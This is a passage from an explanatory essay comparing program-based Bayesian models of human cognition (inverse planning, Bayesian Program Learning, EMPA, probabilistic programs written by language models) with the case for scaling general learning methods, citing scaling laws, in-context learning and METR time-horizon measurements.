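His walk is so informative because it depends on both his beliefs and his tastes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Mexican food is worth 10 points to him and Korean food 6, and that he loses 2 points by walking to the far spot and another 2 by walking back. Eating at the Korean truck without looking is worth 6. Going to look is worth 8 if the Mexican truck is there and 2 if it is not, so he should look only if he thinks the chance that it is there is above two in three. If Mexican food were worth 14 points to him, the chance would only have to be above 40%. An observer therefore has to work out his beliefs and tastes together.

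To do this, the program models the student as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of describing an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, updates its beliefs as it moves, and plans accordingly. For a single action, Bayes' rule becomes:

P(beliefs, desires, what he saw, scene | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | what he saw, old belief) × P(what he saw | scene) × P(old belief, desires, scene)

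The first term is the softmax rule again. The second describes how a rational person would revise a belief based on what they see, and the third depends on what is in the student's line of sight. The last represents the observer's starting assumptions.

Sixteen people watched 73 versions of the scene and rated how much the student liked each food and what he first believed about the hidden spot. The researchers compared the full program with three simpler models.

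| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from his movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The movement cues predicted beliefs about as well as the full program did, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to people's answers. Even then, most of the predictions fell into two clusters that missed the finer differences. The scenes were also less varied than their number suggests, because they came in seven types, such as "checks the far spot and returns". Within a type, the program's predictions about desires had no detectable relation to people's ratings, though its predictions about beliefs still had some. The researchers also left out five scenes in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational person, so the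 results do not show how well the program handles irrational behaviour.

Another experiment tested the program on a problem it was not built for. Participants saw only the student's route and had to infer where three food carts were. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scene, he can see the northern cart from the start, but walks on until he can see the western one, then goes back north without checking the east. The Afghan cart must be in the west and closed, because otherwise he would have kept looking for it, and the northern cart must be the Burmese one. People overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and so did the program. Over 19 scenes, the program's answers correlated 0.91 with people's, compared with 0.61 for a model based on movement cues, which this time had 48 fitted weights.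 This is better evidence for inverse planning than the first set of scenes, because a rule about movements from that set could not simply be reused.

Researchers have also applied inverse planning to goals that involve other people. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) used it to infer whether one agent was trying to help another or get in its way.

### What it would take to go further

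Tenenbaum acknowledges that cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code in every area where such models predict people's reasoning well. For the towers, they used an existing physics engine but wrote new code to interpret its results for each question. For the mazes, they set the penalty for each step and listed the possible goals. Nobody programs a child this way, so a full theory of the mind has to explain where the equivalent of the code comes from, and a general AI would have to write it for itself. Writing each model used to take weeks, but language models now do some of the work.

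The tower program also leaves out the step of looking at the tower, because Battaglia and colleagues gave it the blocks' true positions, with noise added to stand in for imperfect vision. *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) instead used real videos, combining a physics engine with deep learning to infer properties such as mass and friction.

Judging a tower takes little computation if a handful of simulations is enough, but the computation needed for inverse planning can grow very quickly, because the program has to work out what a sensible person would do under every combination of facts, beliefs and desires that it considers. Three carts in three places, two of which might be closed, can be arranged in 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. With eight carts in eight places, seven of which might be closed, there are more than 5 million arrangements, before counting the different beliefs that the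 student might start with. No known method efficiently finds the best plan in every problem where the agent sees only part of the scene, though by 2017 approximate methods could handle some problems with millions of possible states. Baker and colleagues do not claim that people consider all the combinations at once. An observer might estimate the student's desires first and then use them to work out what he had believed.

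Most of the evidence comes from block towers and small grids, typically with 10 to 23 participants. Later work has often used similar scenes. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extended the approach to sentences about what someone believes, but tested it on an agent solving a doors-and-keys puzzle on a grid. Simple scenes let researchers control what people see, and Baker and colleagues argued in 2009 that finding a way through a maze has much in common with more natural tasks. However, a grid has known rules and a short list of possible goals. Someone who stops and turns round in a real street may have forgotten their keys or recognised a friend, and inverse planning can consider those explanations only if they are on its list.

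## How program-based systems learn from a few examples

The programs for towers and goals use knowledge that researchers wrote into them. To learn a new concept, a system has to choose among many possible rules or programs, and Bayesian inference can often make that choice from very few examples.

In the number game, a task from Tenenbaum's 1999 doctoral thesis, someone thinks of a rule that picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, then gives random examples that fit it. Suppose the examples are 10, 30, 60 and 80. "Even numbers" and "multiples of ten" both fit, but most people would guess multiples of ten, because it would be a strange coincidence for four random even numbers all to end in zero. The range contains 50 even numbers and 10 multiples of ten, so any one example has a 1 in 50 chance of coming up under the first rule and a 1 in 10 chance under the second. For four independent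 draws:

P(examples | multiples of ten) / P(examples | even numbers) = (1/10)⁴ / (1/50)⁴ = 5⁴ = 625

Each example multiplies the odds in favour of "multiples of ten" by five. Someone who considers only these two rules and starts out thinking "even numbers" five times as likely would be undecided after seeing 10, and would give 42 a 50% chance of fitting the rule. After all four examples, they would favour "multiples of ten" by 125 to 1 and give 42 a chance below 1%.

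This works only if the examples are drawn from the numbers that fit the rule. If someone instead picked numbers from the whole range, asked whether each one fitted, and happened to get four yeses, the answers would fit both rules equally well and wouldn't favor either.

Learning also depends on the prior, which is how likely the learner thinks each rule is before seeing any examples. "Multiples of ten except 20 and 70" covers only eight numbers, so the four examples are (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times as likely under that rule as under "multiples of ten". Nobody guesses it, because its prior is so low. A few examples are enough only for a learner who can already think of the right rule and has sensible expectations about which rules are likely. Much of the argument over program-based learning is about where those expectations come from.

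### Characters as drawing programs

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) matched people on the Characters Challenge. Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum described it in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Its program for drawing a character sets the number of pen strokes, builds each stroke from short movements, and places it relative to earlier strokes, for example starting halfway along the first one. Running the program again with slight random changes gives another version of the same character, as if someone else had written it.

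BPL learns its prior from recordings of people drawing characters from other alphabets. The recordings show how many strokes characters usually have, which movements are common, how strokes tend to join and how much one person's version differs from another's. Given a single picture of a new character, BPL works out several ways a pen could have produced it and keeps the most probable ones. To recognise the character in another picture, it checks how easily each candidate character's program could be adjusted to draw that picture.

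In the main test, people and machines saw a character drawn by one person and had to find the same character among 20 drawn by another. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Network trained to judge whether two pictures show the same character | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |

BPL could also draw new versions of a character from one example. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

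The comparison with the networks was not quite even, because BPL learned from recorded pen movements and the networks only from finished pictures. But this difference is also part of the argument for BPL, since its designers thought the networks lacked knowledge of how characters are drawn.

### Learning the rules of a game

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to simple Atari-style video games. Their system, EMPA, learns a game's rules as a program and uses the program to plan. They call this theory-based reinforcement learning because the system starts with something like a child's intuitive theory that the world contains objects, some of which have goals.

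An EMPA program has three parts: how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds collide, and what wins or loses the game. With ten kinds of object, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ such programs are possible. EMPA can still learn fast because it assumes that the same collision always has the same effect. If the player's character touches a blue square and disappears, EMPA can rule out every program in which blue squares are harmless. Ten kinds of object make only 45 different pairs, so a few dozen collisions can settle most of the rules. EMPA therefore plans routes to kinds of object it has not yet touched. Once it has a good program, it simulates possible moves and searches for a way to win.

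The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with about 20 people playing each. Every object was a plain coloured square, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per step. A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than theirs on about two-thirds. Double DQN, an improved version of the network that did poorly on Frostbite, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, over 1,000 times on 45 and over 10,000 times on 22. In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as a typical person. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for the first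 two levels and had not finished the rest after a million.

Most of that gap comes from EMPA's head start. Tsividis and colleagues say that Double DQN is not a serious rival account of human learning, because it starts with no knowledge and is still moving at random when most people have finished. EMPA also received a list of the objects and their positions, so it did not have to find them in a picture. More importantly, it wrote its programs in part of the language used to write the games, so the true rules were probably among those it could consider. The researchers call it an open question whether the approach would work as well in a world that fits its assumptions less closely.

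The shared language only partly explains EMPA's performance. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random moves, the system failed badly on many games, even though it could still express their rules.

Later systems have an LLM write the rules. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes one called TheoryCoder, which solved puzzle games that EMPA had struggled with. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes its successor, which also has an LLM write the higher-level concepts it plans with. The researchers compare these with hand-engineered concepts.

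### From a sentence to a program

LLMs can also connect such programs to ordinary language. In rational meaning construction, an LLM translates what someone says into a probabilistic program, and the system then reasons by Bayesian inference. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tug-of-war tournament. Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then both of them together. A newcomer, Gabe, then beats Josh. Gabe may be very strong, or Josh may not have been trying.

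The researchers wrote the background program themselves. It gives each player a strength, drawn from a bell curve around 50, and a laziness between 0 and 1, which determines how often the player pulls at less than full strength. The side that pulls harder wins. The LLM, an OpenAI model called Codex, gets this program and a few sample translations. It then turns each new statement into a condition and each question into a query. In simplified notation, the upset and the question about Gabe become:

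`condition(won_against(gabe, josh))`
`query(strength(gabe))`

To answer, the computer runs the program many times, discards every run that contradicts a condition, and looks at Gabe's strength in the remaining runs. An example with invented numbers shows how this separates strength from effort. Suppose Gabe is strong in 20% of runs and Josh slacks off in 10%. Anyone can beat Josh when he slacks off. When he tries, a strong Gabe beats him half the time and an ordinary Gabe never does.

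Out of 1,000 runs, Gabe is strong in 200. He wins all 20 of those in which Josh slacks off and half of the other 180, for a total of 110 wins. He is ordinary in the other 800 and wins only the 80 in which Josh slacks off. So 190 runs match the story. Gabe is strong in 110 of them (58%), and Josh slacks off in 100 (53%).

If a friend adds that Josh is often lazy, the program has him slack off in 80% of runs. Gabe then wins 820 times. He is strong in only 180 of those wins, or 22%, while Josh slacked off in 98% of them. The remark about Josh has changed the conclusion about Gabe, as people would expect.

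The LLM has to turn vague words into numbers. In one of the researchers' dialogues, it translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. These thresholds seem reasonable, but another listener could easily choose different ones.

Tenenbaum reports that the first test comparing rational meaning construction with people reused the tables of red and yellow blocks from the earlier physics experiments, but described them in words. An LLM translated phrases such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into scenes for a physics simulation. The average result over a few translations, with a few simulations of each, predicted people's answers almost as well as the original model had from pictures.

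His evidence that an LLM alone does worse is less direct. He cites a January 2025 study in which the leading vision models of the time matched people poorly on block towers. Those models worked from pictures, so they may have failed at seeing the blocks rather than at reasoning about them.

### A new model for each situation

The tug-of-war program above has no place for a pulled muscle. People cope with such news easily, and Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that they do it by building a small mental model for each situation, containing only what seems relevant. Their version of this idea, the model synthesis architecture, has an LLM write the whole program. One of their stories has Kay winning the first tug-of-war match but pulling a shoulder muscle. The system handles it in four steps:

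1. The LLM translates the facts and questions into code. At this stage the code refers to things that the program does not yet define, such as whether Kay has pulled a muscle.
2. It describes in English what could matter and how those things affect one another. It writes eight versions, scores them and keeps the best.
3. It turns that description into a working program. In this case it gave every player a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and reduced an injured player's strength by 30%.
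4. The computer runs the program and discards the runs that contradict the story, as before.

The researchers tested this on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. People judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried or how well they had shot in a particular round, and who would win next. Seventy-eight people read a full explanation of how each sport worked, and 80 read only a brief one. Another 20 judged stories to which other participants had added a surprise, such as an energy drink or an injury.

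In all three experiments, the system's answers generally matched people's about as closely as two halves of the human group matched each other. They were closer overall than those of the same LLM, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on its own, whether it answered directly or after reasoning step by step. The advantage was largest for the stories with surprises, but on biathlon the LLM alone did about as well. The LLM tended to give too much weight to upsets. A single loss by a fast canoeist could reverse its answer about who was faster, even when the other races supported the original answer.

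These results are promising, but the comparison gave the full system an advantage. Its prompts included example programs for other sports, while the LLM alone received little more than the instructions people got. The human answers were also noisy, which makes it easier to match people as well as they match one another, and the test with surprises used only nine stories. Llama 3.1 is far behind today's best models. Wong and colleagues expect that models trained to reason would do better alone, but would also write better programs.

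A newer study suggests that stronger models do not automatically reason as these programs do. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write thousands of stories, about sport, healthcare and other subjects, along with programs to answer questions about them. The answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were further from the programs' answers than those from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model. Because an LLM wrote the programs, Gemini could differ from them without being wrong. But when the researchers trained Llama on the programs' answers, it moved closer to both the programs' answers and people's judgements, including on patterns of wins and losses that it had not trained on. A network can therefore learn to do some of this reasoning without running a program.

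### The hand-picked-prior objection

The main objection to program-based learning is that researchers do the hard part by deciding which rules the system can consider and how likely each one is. With a good enough choice, almost any learner would need only a few examples. Wong and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that structured models have long faced this kind of criticism, because researchers design a representation for one small domain at a time. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) likewise attributes the models' relatively narrow success to their custom programming languages, though it describes many of those successes as valuable.

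EMPA is open to the objection even though it treats all its possible programs as equally likely at the start, because the language of those programs already contains objects, collisions, chasing and winning. The objection applies less to BPL, because it learned from other alphabets how characters tend to look, and one model could both recognise and draw them. But people built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes, which would not help BPL recognise a face.

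LLMs make it possible to test how much the hand-picking matters. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, had GPT-4 suggest rules in English and Python, and used Bayesian inference to weigh them. For the number game, their prior favours short descriptions, and each extra word makes a rule about 2.7 times less likely. "Multiples of ten except 20 and 70" is four words longer than "multiples of ten", so it starts out about 55 times less likely. This penalty outweighs the 2.4 to 1 advantage the longer rule gets from covering fewer numbers.

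This system also explains an order effect that exact Bayesian inference cannot. People who see 30, 31, 33 and then 24, 21, 36, 39 tend to settle on "numbers around 30". If 31 comes near the end, they tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. Exact inference multiplies the same probabilities in either case, so the order should make no difference. The GPT-4 system, which considers only a limited set of rules and revises them as new numbers arrive, shows the same effect as people. Cutting the set from 70 rules to 20 also reproduced people's tendency to stick more firmly to their first idea when distracted.

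Piriyakulkij and colleagues used much the same method for 250 rules that transform lists of numbers, and for a game in which players build arrangements of shapes to discover a hidden rule. With only five suggestions at a time, the method predicted people's accuracy on the lists better than a specialised system that searched up to 500,000 programs for each example. On the shapes, it fitted people better than a model designed for that experiment. This is good evidence that the earlier successes did not depend on tailoring every detail to the task. The researchers still did some tailoring, using a different formula for the prior in each of the three tasks and fitting the error rate to people's answers in at least two.

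LLMs have also extended program-based models to problems too varied to model by hand. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied people's mistakes on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. They gave an LLM the correct program for a puzzle and one person's wrong answer, and asked it for small edits to the program that would produce that answer. The LLM succeeded for 49% of the mistakes they analysed. The edited programs were usually simpler than the correct ones, and some fit only part of the evidence the person had seen.

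That suggests many mistakes come from following a simpler rule rather than from random slips. But the LLM saw each wrong answer before explaining it, so the method has not been shown to predict what someone will get wrong. It also still relies on a language that people designed for manipulating ARC's grids.

When a system uses an LLM, its prior comes from the human writing the LLM was trained on rather than from the researcher's choices. That may be good enough for engineering, since nobody has to work out in advance how a pulled muscle affects a tug-of-war. But the hybrid depends on the success of scaling, so it is better described as a way to use a scaled model than as a replacement for one. Tenenbaum argues that the LLM can be fairly small, because it only has to interpret language while the program does the reasoning. This argument is more convincing for rational meaning construction,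 where the LLM mostly translates, than for model synthesis, where it also has to supply knowledge about injuries and energy drinks.

The hybrids leave open the question of how people learn. Children do not start with knowledge from the internet, whereas Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept that their system cannot learn anything its LLM does not already understand. The model synthesis system had a similar limit. It could recombine ideas from its example programs, but it struggled with an injury that affected only later matches until the researchers gave it an example involving the order of events. Children must either be born with the idea of before and after or acquire it in some other way.

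## The case for scaling general learning methods

Supporters of scaling expect general learning methods to replace even the parts of hybrid systems that people still write by hand, and the history of AI provides some support for this view.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of this argument. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power win in the end, by a large margin. His reasoning has five steps:

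1. The cost of computing falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available within years.
2. Researchers like to build in what they know about a problem. This helps during a single project, when the amount of compute hardly changes.
3. In the long run the built-in knowledge stops helping, and it complicates the system in ways that make extra compute harder to use.
4. Search (trying out many possibilities) and learning keep improving with more compute, and eventually overtake systems that rely on human knowledge.
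5. Researchers should therefore build in only general methods of discovery, and leave out what people have already discovered.

A program using deep search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they objected that people don't play by brute force. Programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves had similar success at Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks likewise replaced hand-written searches for edges and simple solid shapes.

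Sutton picked these cases with hindsight, and all of them have a clear measure of success and plenty of data or easy ways to practice, while a household robot lacks both. Critics also reply that the winning networks contain built-in structure, and Sutton mentions that modern vision networks use convolution. Convolution greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer that connects every pixel to each of 10,000 units needs 100 million weights. A convolutional layer that reuses one 3 by 3 filter across the whole picture needs nine. This works because an edge looks the same wherever it appears, which researchers knew before any training began.

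Every approach builds in some structure, so the disagreement is about what to build in. Sutton would leave out simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, but Lake and colleagues would include objects and agents. Symmetries fit awkwardly on Sutton's list because convolution builds one in by treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A more defensible version of the lesson is that built-in structure should be simple, useful for many problems, and no obstacle to using more compute. Convolution meets that standard, and a general notion of an object might, but a hand-written list of someone's possible goals does not.

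### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws give a way to work out how much a given amount of compute will reduce a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Sutton's argument includes no way to calculate the improvement from a given amount of compute. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

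Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.
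- A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from the training runs. The exponents a and b determine how fast the extra losses shrink.

The published value of b is 0.28. Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 1/2^0.28, or 0.82, which removes 18% of the loss that comes from limited data. Halving that loss takes about 12 times as much data.

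The total changes much less, because E is by far the largest term. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to another collection of web text and got 0.353 for both exponents. With those constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text should have a loss of 1.869 + 0.078 + 0.077 = 2.024. Doubling the text would lower the loss to 2.008, an improvement of less than 1%.

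Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute a larger model has to train on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute on far less text.

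Later work has qualified this law too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly when researchers extend it from small training runs to much larger ones. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often deliberately go far beyond this ratio, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run.

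A 1% improvement in prediction would matter little if it brought no new abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, links abilities directly to the loss on OpenAI's own test data. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step at 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. But Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers can forecast the next model's loss with some success, but they cannot use the scaling law to predict whether it will have a particular ability, such as understanding a seesaw.

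### How prediction led to few-shot learning

In 2020, GPT-3 showed that a language model could learn a task from a few examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. Given "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, milk:", such a model continues with "lait". Its weights stay the same, and it adapts only because the examples affect what it computes next.

The number game described earlier helps to explain why training on prediction can produce this ability. Suppose each training sequence consists of numbers drawn at random from those that fit one of two rules, and "even numbers" is the rule five times as often as "multiples of ten". After 10, 30, 60 and 80, Bayesian inference favours multiples of ten by 125 to 1. The next number should therefore end in zero with a probability of 125/126 + (1/126 × 1/5), or 99.4%. The model with the lowest average loss gives exactly this probability. Gradient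 descent therefore pushes a network towards the Bayesian answer, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network and it may never reach that answer exactly.

Ordinary text is full of lists, tables and translated phrases that follow a pattern the reader can pick up from the first few items. Pretraining on such text works as a kind of meta-learning, even though the only training task is to predict the next token.

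Attention makes this possible in a transformer by letting the network use earlier parts of the input when it predicts the next token. One simple circuit, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Josh beat Lio" appears once and "Josh beat" appears again later, the circuit makes "Lio" a more likely prediction. More abstract versions probably match items that are similar but not identical.

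The translation example may involve little new learning, because the model was already trained on plenty of French and the examples mainly show which task to do. Invented rules are a better test of new learning. In both cases, the model needed a huge amount of training text before a few examples were enough, so in-context learning does not by itself show that networks learn as efficiently as people.

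### Does prediction produce a world model?

A network could predict sequences by modelling the process that produced them or by storing many surface patterns. Researchers can most easily tell which it is doing in small worlds where they know the right model.

Othello is one such world. A legal move has to trap a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on everything that has happened so far. In the 2022 experiment that Transformer describes, researchers found a representation of the board inside a network trained only on moves. They trained a second, much simpler network, called a probe, to work out what was on each square from the first network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece on the internal board, the first network's predicted moves changed to match. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it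 suggests the network was using the board to choose moves.

The New York study points the other way. Its networks gave almost perfect directions for taxi journeys despite their impossible map of the city, but they made far more errors when a journey included detours. Someone with an accurate map understands that the routes onward from a corner are the same however they reached it. A network can accurately predict journeys that resemble its training data without being consistent in this way.

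The two results are compatible. Training a network to predict sequences can give it a usable world model, but accurate predictions do not prove that it has one. The detour is the kind of changed situation in which Lake and colleagues wanted researchers to test networks. Both studies used networks much smaller than today's leading models and trained them on a single kind of sequence, so they show what is possible but not how good an LLM's model of the physical or social world is.

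### Scaling beyond pretraining

Developers have since extended scaling to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Transformer credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but adds that most of the knowledge in models still comes from pretraining.

Developers have also scaled up the computation a model does while answering. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and writing 10,000 tokens of steps takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as writing ten. A model can also make several attempts and check them. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time. Repeated attempts help most when answers are easy to check, as formal proofs are. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit,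 and current systems rely on both.

Pretraining loss misses most of these gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared it with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported his figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
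|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that period, OpenAI gave o1 and o3 extra reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They scored well above GPT-4o, which had almost the same loss, and above GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining. The loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.2, so pretraining had not reached its limit.

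### What the route had achieved by late 2026

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

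Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to combine LLMs with symbolic reasoning, had told Transformer that even the most advanced LLMs might never invent anything truly new. That view is now hard to defend. A mathematician took part in the proof, and Lean is itself a symbolic system that people designed, so the result is not purely a success for learned networks. But the proof does not depend on explicit models of objects or other minds, and it shows how far a system can get in mathematics without the developmental path that Tenenbaum recommends.

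METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on longer tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, equivalent to about tenfold growth a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

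The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's time horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newer models are getting closer to an acceptable standard, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.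 That is fast progress, but well short of what a 27-hour horizon might suggest. Skill at checkable tasks seems to carry over only partly to messier work, and nobody has yet shown that the structured approach would do better there.

### If better algorithms drive the gains

These results are not simple evidence for scaling, because they did not come from more compute alone. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

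Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the causes of pretraining progress by combining public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. However, they used very small training runs and suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They think model research mainly made it possible to use more compute, by preventing large training runs from breaking down.

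The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate because some algorithms produce large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run with 100,000 times the compute. The larger gain depends on both the method and the compute.

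If "scaling" means running the same recipe with more compute, it explains only part of the recent progress. Sutton meant the broader idea of relying on general methods that improve as compute grows, and better algorithms fit that description. The changes that Patel and Han list include better optimisers, methods for stabilising training and filters for web text. None of them is an explicit model of objects, agents or causes, so the importance of algorithms does not show that building in such models is the right approach. However, the leading companies keep their newest methods secret, so outsiders cannot check whether those methods also lack such models.

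The broader meaning weakens the claim made for scaling, because almost any improvement to a network can count as a general method. To be meaningful, the claim has to rule something out, such as the possibility that a built-in model of objects gives an advantage that learning cannot match with more compute.

AI systems may soon do the research that settles whether built-in knowledge helps. 80,000 Hours, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. METR ruled out extra compute as the cause, and its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sutton wanted the search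 for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". If an automated researcher discovered that explicit models of objects help and built them in, Sutton could cite the result as support for his view, and so could Lake and colleagues.

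## The case for learning human abilities instead of building them in

Researchers can agree with Lake and colleagues about what people do well without wanting to program those abilities into a machine. Two of the replies that the journal printed alongside the 2017 article argue that networks should learn the abilities instead.

### Two replies from 2017

*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is a reply to Lake and colleagues from 19 researchers at DeepMind, including its head, Demis Hassabis, and Peter Battaglia, who had worked on the block-tower simulation. They accept the abilities on Lake and colleagues' list as "target goals". They also agree that people rely on rich internal models, and that knowledge of physics and other minds is especially useful because it applies almost everywhere. But they put more weight on autonomy: a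 machine should build its own models and work out how to use them, with as little hand engineering as possible.

Advocates of learning mainly question how far hand design can go. Programmers can borrow theories from the mature sciences of physics and theory of mind, but nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even playing the video game Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, cold water, polar bears and what it means to lose a life.

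In the model synthesis architecture, an LLM writes the models, which partly answers this objection. But the LLM got its knowledge from training, which supports DeepMind's view that most knowledge will have to be learned.

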